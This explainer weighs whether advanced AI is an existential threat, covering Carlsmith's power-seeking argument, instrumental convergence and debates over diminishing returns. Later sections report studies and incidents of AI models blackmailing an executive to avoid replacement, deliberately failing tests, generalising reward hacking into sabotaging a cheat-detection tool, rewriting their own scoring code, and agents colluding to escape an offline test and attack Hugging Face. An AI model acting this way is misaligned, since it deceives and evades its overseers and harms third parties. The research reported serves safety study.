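# Whether advanced AI is an existential threat, and whether diminishing returns will limit it

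## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or to another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The worry goes back at least to 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day rule the world. In 1951 Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each machine building a better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

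People disagree about whether the danger from AI comes from people who use it to do harm or from AI systems that nobody controls any longer. They also disagree about how far the technology will go, since many expect "diminishing returns", where each further gain takes more resources and matters less. People often argue about both questions at once, which makes it hard to tell what they disagree about.

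### The dispute in public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems, also signed, but leaders from Meta did not. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories and noted the absence of Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, who led AI research at Meta.

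The sentence does not include how AI would cause a catastrophe. One person could sign it for fear of engineered plagues and another for fear of AI escaping human control, and the two might agree only that the risk should be a priority.

Three weeks later, on 22 June 2023, four researchers debated the question in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Bengio, of the Quebec institute Mila, and Max Tegmark, of MIT, as speaking for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, as speaking against it.

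Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023) reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33% opposed it, and that 92% said they might change their minds. But the organisers' final tally, which a reader copied into the comments under von Wendt's post, was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, on a swing of three points.

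That swing is not very reliable. The voting system apparently broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for votes by email, and von Wendt (who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark) points out that nobody knows how many people replied. An earlier count was 61 to 39. On any of these figures, a clear majority of the voters still thought the threat was existential.

### What would count, and what would cause it

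An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove would count as the second kind, even if most people lived through it.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in the AI safety textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster "catastrophic" rather than "existential" if it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, counts as catastrophic by this definition. So the bar for "existential" is very high. A cyberattack that emptied a country's banks would be appalling but nowhere near it, and anyone who offers such an attack as evidence of existential risk also needs to explain how it would lead to an existential disaster.

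Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, with the system doing what its user wants. For example, a criminal might use a model to find a hole in a hospital's software and write the code that exploits it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes criminals already using AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces selling ready-made AI tools to people who lack the skill to attack unaided.

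Misalignment means a system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, developers might reward a program whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the program might learn to tamper with the tests. In an interview that the Canadian outlet The Hub recorded before the debate, Tegmark contrasted this with a mass killer who owns a perfectly obedient AI, and said that in that case the human is unaligned.

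Loss of control means AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. An example would be a system that copies itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries, pays the rent with money it earns online, and keeps running after its developer switches off the original.

Misalignment and loss of control are different, though easily confused. If the developers notice the test-tampering program and delete it, their system was misaligned, but they never lost control of it. Loss of control can also start without misalignment. A person might release a system with orders to spread and resist removal. The system would be doing exactly what its user asked until the user tried to recall it and couldn't.

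Some harms involve neither misuse nor a sudden takeover. Some are accidents, such as when a model misreads a patient's chart and recommends a lethal dose, though no one meant harm and the model had no hidden aim. Others build up gradually. Tegmark told The Hub about one way this could happen: companies that keep human managers lose out to companies that hand decisions to AI, then the same happens to armies, and then to governments. No one seizes power, and each step is a sensible choice for whoever makes it, but eventually people are no longer in control and the economy no longer needs them.

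Researchers classify these remaining risks differently. Grey and Segerie put the gradual harms under "systemic risks", along with mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and they treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also uses three headings, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions in that scheme. The summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, groups it with faulty code and misleading medical advice, although loss of control could end human self-government. No scheme will separate the risks cleanly. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit any single category.

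### How developers build and run a model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output it produces for a given input. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. The model learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming it in.

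Next comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or programs to write, a person or another program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored better. (This is where the test-tampering example belongs. The score only stands in for what the developers want, and sometimes a model can raise the score without doing the job.)

Inference is running a finished model. Compute is the calculation used in training or inference, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Inference scaling means using more compute for each answer, for instance by letting the model write out long reasoning before it replies.

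The balance between the stages of training has shifted. In 2023 Bengio told The Hub that the recent advances "were just due to scaling up computing and data size". By 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers saw improvements coming increasingly from "post-training", the refinement that follows the first stage. Diminishing returns in one stage may therefore not stop a developer from making large gains in another.

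An AI agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. One agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, according to AAP. An agent can take a dangerous action itself, whereas a chatbot can only give dangerous advice that a person then has to act on. For this reason, nearly every argument about loss of control involves agents.

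### Four claims with one name

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of input buys less output than the last. The phrase is empty until someone says which input and which output, and in arguments about AI people use it for at least four different claims:

1. Each extra unit of compute removes less of a model's error than the unit before. (Researchers fit formulas to this pattern and call them scaling laws.)
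2. Capability grows more slowly from one year to the next.
3. Each extra unit of research effort produces less progress.
4. Each extra step in capability brings less power in the real world, whether that means money, weapons or influence.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. A hypothetical company sells a bookkeeping model. Each year it buys 10 more units of compute, the model's error rate falls by one point, and the longest job the model can finish grows by an hour. Each year the company's 100 researchers also find four useful training tricks, and the extra hour of ability brings in another million dollars of sales. None of these returns is diminishing. The cases that follow change one of them at a time.

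Suppose compute becomes less effective, so that cutting the error rate by one point takes 10 units of compute one year, 20 the next and 40 the year after. If the company buys the extra compute, its spending rises, but the error rate, the job length and the sales all carry on as before.

Or suppose compute works as well as ever, but the lenders lose patience and the company can afford 10 new units, then 5, then 2. The longest job grows by an hour, then half an hour, then twelve minutes. Progress has slowed sharply, although a unit of compute, a researcher and an hour of ability are each worth as much as before.

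Or good ideas become scarce, and the same four tricks take 200 researchers, then 400. If the company hires them, nothing else changes.

Or the technical side works perfectly, but hardly any customer has a bookkeeping job longer than three hours. Going from three-hour jobs to four-hour jobs is then as real a gain in the model's ability as going from two to three, but it adds almost nothing to sales.

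Much of the confusion comes from switching between these terms. LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that every process that looks exponential "eventually saturates", with the curve bending into an S as it meets physical limits. That is a claim about growth over time. Asked in effect when the curve would bend, he said he didn't know, and he didn't say how high it would go either. An S-curve could flatten well below human ability or far above it, and those outcomes would leave humanity in very different positions.

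"Capability" is a loose term because it covers skills that don't improve at the same rate. heise online reports that models that excel at complex work still fail at simple tasks like counting objects.

### The main positions

On where the danger lies, people hold roughly these views:

- Loss of control is the main danger, because systems far more capable than people, with aims nobody intended, could stop anyone from correcting them (Bostrom's argument).
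- Misuse is the main danger, because people who want to do great harm already exist and AI could supply the skills they lack.
- Both are existential dangers, as Bengio and Tegmark argued in Toronto.
- The likeliest route is gradual, with people handing over decisions until they have none left to make.
- Safety is an engineering problem like making jet engines reliable, and people will solve it or else not build the thing (LeCun).
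- Bad actors are the only plausible route, and society has too many layers of protection for even them to end it (Mitchell).
- Talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as spreading disinformation and bias.

On diminishing returns there are fewer:

- Gains will shrink until they stop mattering, because today's methods lack something essential or because the inputs run out.
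- Gains will continue for as long as developers can keep increasing the inputs.
- AI systems will take over AI research and build better AI systems, which will build better ones still (recursive self-improvement), and this will outrun any tendency for gains to shrink.
- It hardly matters, because systems that exist already, or will soon, are dangerous enough.

A view on one question doesn't settle the other. In his interview with The Hub, Bengio granted that current systems lacked some ingredients of human thought and that finding them might take a few years or decades. He said he would be worried even if it took twenty years, given how slowly the world had acted on climate change. LeCun also thought that essential components were missing, and he bet that language models of the current type would disappear within five years, by the middle of 2028. He was not worried, and said he had a design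 in mind for safe AI, though no one had built it yet, "so we don't know if it works".

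## The argument that AI systems could escape human control

The best-known case for AI as an existential threat is about loss of control. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out its central idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom built much of *Superintelligence* on it. The most detailed version comes from a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into premises and gave each one a probability. In outline, it goes like this:

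1. Developers will build very capable AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that nobody intended.
3. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources, more options and nobody able to switch the system off, so these systems will tend to seek those things.
4. People will fail to stop or correct them.
5. The failure will grow until humanity has permanently lost its power over the future.

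A system can have an "aim" in this sense without having feelings. A chess program aims to win in the sense that, whatever its opponent does, it picks moves that lead towards a win.

The argument needs all five premises, and critics have attacked each of them. If all five hold, AI systems would actively resist human efforts to regain control. Carlsmith points out that this differs from an industrial accident such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the clean-up.

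### Whether developers will build systems that plan

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could still be worse than people at many tasks, so this standard is less demanding than Bostrom's "superintelligence".

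Carlsmith expects these planning systems mainly because they would be useful. A customer can give one an objective and leave it to work out the steps, whereas a tool that doesn't plan needs a person to decide what to ask it for. Planning might also emerge from training without anyone aiming for it. But Carlsmith says it would be a substantial source of comfort if collections of narrow tools turned out to do most jobs just as well.

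Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that people use "goal-directed" in two senses. In the strict sense, a goal-directed system always picks whichever option scores highest on one fixed measure. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect its score, which is nearly everything. In the loose sense, a goal-directed system tends to get a certain job done. Customers will pay for the loose kind, and Grace doubts that they want the strict kind. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house every day without looking for new ways to do it or trying to take over the neighbourhood.

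Some people reply that a loosely organised system would make its preferences consistent over time, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Grace isn't sure that it would succeed. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences are still circular.

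Carlsmith argues that an AI system will tend to seek power if power would help it achieve its aim and its model of the world reflects this. He deliberately avoids the stronger assumption that AI systems maximise anything. He admits that this part of his argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead him.

Part of Grace's objection looks weaker now than when she made it. She imagined that, if she was right, demand would be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. Companies have since put a great deal of work into agents. But her distinction still matters, because an agent that can finish a long programming job might still be closer to the tidying robot than to a strict maximiser.

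### Whether their aims will differ from what people intended

A misaligned program, in Carlsmith's sense, is competent at something its designer didn't want, like an employee who is good at stealing from the company. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price isn't misaligned, because it was pursuing its designer's goal, but badly.

This can happen because the score only approximates what developers want, as with the program that tampered with its tests. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that was meant to finish a boat race but earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another case, people rated how well a simulated hand grasped an object, and the hand learned to move so that it only looked like it was grasping.

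Both mistakes are easy to fix once someone notices them, but people rate what they can see and understand. As AI systems do work that is harder to check, the gap between work that is good and work that looks good to the rater widens, and the systems have more ways to exploit it.

An AI system can also learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is perfect, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose developers train an office robot to bring coffee to Maria, who always sits at the desk by the window. The robot might learn to take coffee to Maria, or it might learn to take it to that desk. Both behaviours earn the same score on every training run, so the scores can't distinguish them. If the robot has learned to go to the desk and Maria moves, it will still deliver coffee skilfully, but to whoever now sits by the window.

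Carlsmith mentions that some people use human evolution as a larger example. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as friends and work.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann adapted the argument to today's training methods in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They suggest that a sufficiently capable model will learn about its own situation, including that people are training it and how they score it. It could then learn to do whatever scores well, even when the developers would object if they noticed. It might also develop broad aims that carry over to situations it never met in training. If it plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to behave well during training whatever those aims are, because the developers would change it if it behaved badly. The developers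 could then learn very little about its aims from its good behaviour in training.

Carlsmith expects smarter systems to understand what people want, but he doesn't think this solves the problem of making them pursue it. A system could understand what people want and still pursue other goals.

Grace thinks AI systems' aims may end up close enough to human values. People's values differ too, and someone else's values controlling the future isn't usually what anyone means by a catastrophe, so an AI system's values could also be slightly off without causing one. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but programs that learned from many photographs almost never do. A program that learns values from many examples might likewise avoid leaving out anything vital.

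This is a good answer to the worry that a tiny error in a system's values must ruin everything. Grace acknowledges that it doesn't answer the worry about a system that hides its aims, because if training produces a system that only pretends to share people's values, its real values could be almost anything. Carlsmith is himself far from certain about this part of the argument. He says that in practice a system needs to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, which is much easier than behaving well in every possible situation.

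### Whether most aims lead to seeking power

The third premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final aims will tend to share intermediate ones. Bostrom's list of these intermediate aims, which builds on Omohundro's, includes staying in existence, keeping one's final aims unchanged, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

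Misalignment alone needn't lead an AI system to escape human control. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and has a flaw that makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. The flaw could do serious harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future. The system becomes much more dangerous if it also breaks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid.

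Carlsmith's favourite illustration is an OpenAI experiment with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI players for staying hidden and the other for spotting them. Neither team got anything for touching the blocks and ramps lying around. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders learned to grab the ramp first and lock it away. This shows that resource-gathering can emerge from training that never rewards it directly. But it was a very simple world, and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour. (There is a more recent and less tidy case: in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were attacking the company Hugging Face worked to get themselves better internet access, partly because it might come in handy.)

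LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued that this line of thought confuses intelligence with a desire for power. Pinker sees no reason why "intelligent agents must turn into ruthless conquistadors", and offers women as an example of highly intelligent beings that didn't. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun argued that humans' drive to dominate evolved as individuals competed to survive and reproduce, and that AI systems, which have no such history, would lack that drive unless someone built it in.

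Carlsmith answers that instrumental convergence does not depend on human nature. The coffee robot needs to stay switched on to be useful, even if nobody gives it a drive to dominate. He also thinks peaceful humans are peaceful partly because gaining power takes them so much effort. Very few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A much more capable system might be able to gain power that easily.

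The simple form of the objection fails, but a better one is that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce something harmless and can punish every grab for power they see in training. This may produce systems that don't consider such plans. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and says that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim that could turn out false for the systems people build. But he is doubtful about this objection because the system would have to understand the world well, plan well, and still reliably overlook the plans that would work best, which he calls "a delicate dance".

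Grace adds that only long-term aims give a system much reason to seek power. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time raising money to improve their chess. She also thinks customers will have limited use for systems with very long-term aims, since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead. That seems right, but a system wouldn't need a hundred-year aim to have a reason to take over. One working on a project that lasts a few years might already have time to benefit from extra resources.

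Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. The best-known result is from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The basic idea can be shown with an agent that can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among ten others. If the eleven outcomes are given different scores at random, being switched off gets the top score in only one case out of eleven. In the other ten, the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in a standard mathematical model of decision-making. Roughly, if one choice keeps open everything that another does and more, then for at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards, the best policy takes the choice with more options.

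How much this proves about real AI is controversial. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to Turner's model and an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The switch-off example has obvious gaps. Developers don't choose a system's aims by shuffling scores, and if they train it to shut down when asked, they are deliberately looking for the one case in eleven. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, while training produces an imperfect one. Finally, staying switched on falls far short of disempowering humanity.

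In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later. But he found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

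The theorems show that a preference for keeping options open needs no special explanation, but they can't establish whether this preference survives training designed to remove it.

### Whether people could correct the problem

Even if some AI systems do seek power, Carlsmith thinks people might well stop them. Early failures in weaker systems would serve as warnings, and after serious ones governments could pass laws and companies could recall products. People have restrained other technologies before. Nuclear accidents led the United States to build fewer reactors, and countries have held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

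To take over, a system would also need computers, money and probably people willing to work for it. Making more advanced chips would require factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. The system's opponents would have AI systems of their own.

An AI system that plans ahead may have a reason to behave well for years after its release, until an attempt to seize power looks likely to succeed. In that case, the failures people catch come mostly from systems that are bad at hiding them, and a long period without known failures isn't very reassuring.

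Competition is another obstacle. If a safer system costs more or works less well, a careful company loses business to a careless one. Even a few careless companies are enough to put dangerous systems into use. If AI systems speed up AI research, there may also be little time between the first warning and a system that people can't stop.

Grace points out that distrust itself would slow this down. If people can't tell what an AI system's goals are, they have a good reason to give important jobs to humans with ordinary tools, even where the AI is somewhat better. When AI systems do work, the money usually goes to their owners. She also doubts that being smarter than people would bring a system much power by itself. These points are strong for systems slightly better than people, but weaker when the advantage is so large that a company that refuses to use the AI goes bankrupt.

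Even a terrible failure might fall well short of what the final premise describes. Carlsmith sets the threshold for a high-impact failure at a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He says there is a very big difference between damage on that scale and the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone.

One could also accept that humanity loses power but deny that this is a catastrophe, since very intelligent systems might all discover the right values and run things well. Carlsmith doubts this, because a program built to lose at chess doesn't start playing to win when it is made smarter. He leaves open that sharing power with AI might someday be right, but he objects to losing power by accident, before people have decided to give it up.

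### From the premises to a probability

Carlsmith himself divides the argument a little differently, into six premises. He gave each premise a probability for the period up to 2070, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, if the earlier ones hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building these systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
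| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith described the numbers as unstable guesses. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

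In May 2022 he raised the figure to over 10%. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. His post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future at "double-digit". This estimate was looser than the earlier ones, with no 2070 deadline or list of premises.

Many critics thought that 5% was too low. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post where readers discussed the report, pointed out that it means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Others said that the method itself pushes the answer down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as an extinction risk, calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that you can make almost any event look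 unlikely, even one that really happens, by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Six stages at 50% each leave less than a 2% chance. But if Trump had passed the first four, he would probably have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chances at the last two should have gone up.

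Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it's hard, three things each have a 90% chance of going wrong. If it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying those chances gives 12.5%. But the true chance that all three go wrong is about 36.5%, because they tend to go wrong together. The first failure is evidence that AI is hard to control, so it raises the chance of the second to 82%. After both, the chance of the third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct 36.5%.

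Multiplying is therefore valid as long as each probability takes the earlier premises into account. Carlsmith tried to do this, and warned that people find it hard. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, which makes his figure a lower bound.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Their overall estimate was 1%. But multiplying their median answers, reported in Carlsmith's follow-up post *Superforecasting the premises*, gives only about 0.5% for humanity losing power, and including the premise that this would be a catastrophe could only lower that figure. The product of the medians doesn't have to match the overall estimate, but the gap is a good reason not to take either number too literally.

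*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many separate ways for something to happen can make it seem more likely than it is. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one. If the real chance of each is 1%, the total is under 10%. Someone who lists many routes to disaster still has to justify the probability assigned to each one.

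### The claim that disaster is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares made a much stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that developers train these systems without understanding what the training produces, so the systems will almost certainly have strange aims that are incompatible with human survival. They also think humanity gets only one real attempt, because safety methods can be tested on systems too weak to take over but must then work the first time on a system that could.

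Their claim begins with "if", so a fair comparison has to leave out Carlsmith's doubts about whether anyone will build powerful systems. His last four premises multiply to about 10%. To get 95% from the same four, each would need an average probability of almost 99%. (Even this comparison is a bit unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares. They are talking only about superintelligent systems, while Carlsmith's 10% also covers weaker ones that would be easier to stop.)

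Years earlier, Soares had praised Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* but called its estimate of the risk "much too low". His own was above 77%. He expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings, and he thought few systems would be both capable enough to cause a frightening disaster and weak enough for people to correct. He preferred to reverse the question and ask how many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

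The largest disagreement is about whether people could correct AI failures. If AI improves gradually and its failures are visible, people will have many chances to learn from them, and near-certainty about extinction looks unjustified. If the first serious failure comes from a system that people can no longer stop, the warnings and new laws Carlsmith hopes for wouldn't help much. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to fear the second case, but they don't show that the first is nearly impossible, which they would need to do to justify their near-certainty about extinction.

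### Which premises can be tested

Some of the argument is conceptual and doesn't depend on experiments. For example, resources help with many aims, and a robot can't deliver coffee if it is switched off. Whether a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe is mostly a question about values.

Researchers can test other parts of the argument by checking whether systems plan, whether training gives them unintended aims, and whether they resist being switched off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a further condition, situational awareness, which means that a system can tell that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Researchers can test for this too. It matters because a system that can't tell training from use will struggle to behave well only while developers are watching.

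Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of this kind, covering eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would carry over to the real world. They rated the evidence for goal misgeneralisation and for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning it pointed towards the danger but had serious limits. The evidence on situational awareness leaned away from the danger. No study scored well on carrying over to the real world.

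The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues add that weak evidence from current models doesn't refute the theory, because the danger might appear only in more capable ones. They are right, but for the same reason no result from today's models could completely refute the theory.

The later premises are the hardest to test. People can practise shutting systems down and see how companies respond to small failures, but nobody can run a trial of humanity losing control. Uuk and colleagues think it may be impossible to responsibly gather realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would have to give it a real chance to do so.

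## What tests and incidents show about AI systems acting against instructions

Researchers can test whether a model will act against instructions by putting it in an invented situation, giving it a reason to disobey, and seeing what it does. Until 2026, almost all the evidence came from experiments like that. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents in their tests had targeted real companies or people.

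### Invented situations

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

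Those numbers are alarming, but a real inbox rarely contains a threat, a secret and a deadline together. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed the experiment, point out that in its scenario the model could protect its goal only through harmful action. A model might therefore have treated blackmail as the answer to a puzzle. Some models also justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival.

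The models may also have noticed that the story was fake. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it wasn't. This suggests that a model could behave worse in use than in testing, though the comparison is imperfect because the model sorted the runs itself. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now tell testing from use and change their behaviour accordingly.

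Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take "covert actions", which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to their task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 read that a high score on chemistry questions would prevent its release, and got some of them wrong on purpose. The researchers then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against covert actions before acting. Across 26 tests unlike those in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

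That is roughly a thirtyfold drop, so training can change this behaviour. But the researchers designed the tests to tempt the models, so the 13% doesn't measure how often o3 misled ordinary users. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they identified a situation as a test, so part of the improvement may come from models getting better at spotting tests.

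In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) and compare them with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which exists to find dangers in AI, so they have no obvious reason to play those dangers down. Some of the ape researchers reported that their animals built sentences in sign language, but others who reviewed films of one chimpanzee, Nim, concluded that he was mostly copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers read human traits into animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that researchers on scheming should take care not to repeat these mistakes.

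Their criticism applies most clearly to the blackmail scenario. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may finish the plot as a thriller would. The threat to the executive is the same either way, but the explanation matters for predicting the model's behaviour, because a model that is playing a part in a story may act quite differently when nothing around it resembles one.

### Cheating that spreads

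The email scenarios can't show how a model would develop a bad aim. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic looked at one possible source, reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the job properly.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents that explained how to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could cheat on. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on a tool for catching cheating models, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts. When they asked what its goals were, in about half of its answers it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved.

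When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only when it goes against the model's instructions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model its cheating methods and never released the model to the public. But the tasks came from ordinary training, so the experiment is closer to what developers do than the email scenarios are.

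In an earlier experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to game. Some models then rewrote the code that scored them, although nobody had trained them to. According to Uuk and colleagues, this happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless stopped it completely.

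### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. In each problem, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation traces the trouble to problems that had no solution. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these problems set up a message board on a shared internal system and asked for help. Within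 hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

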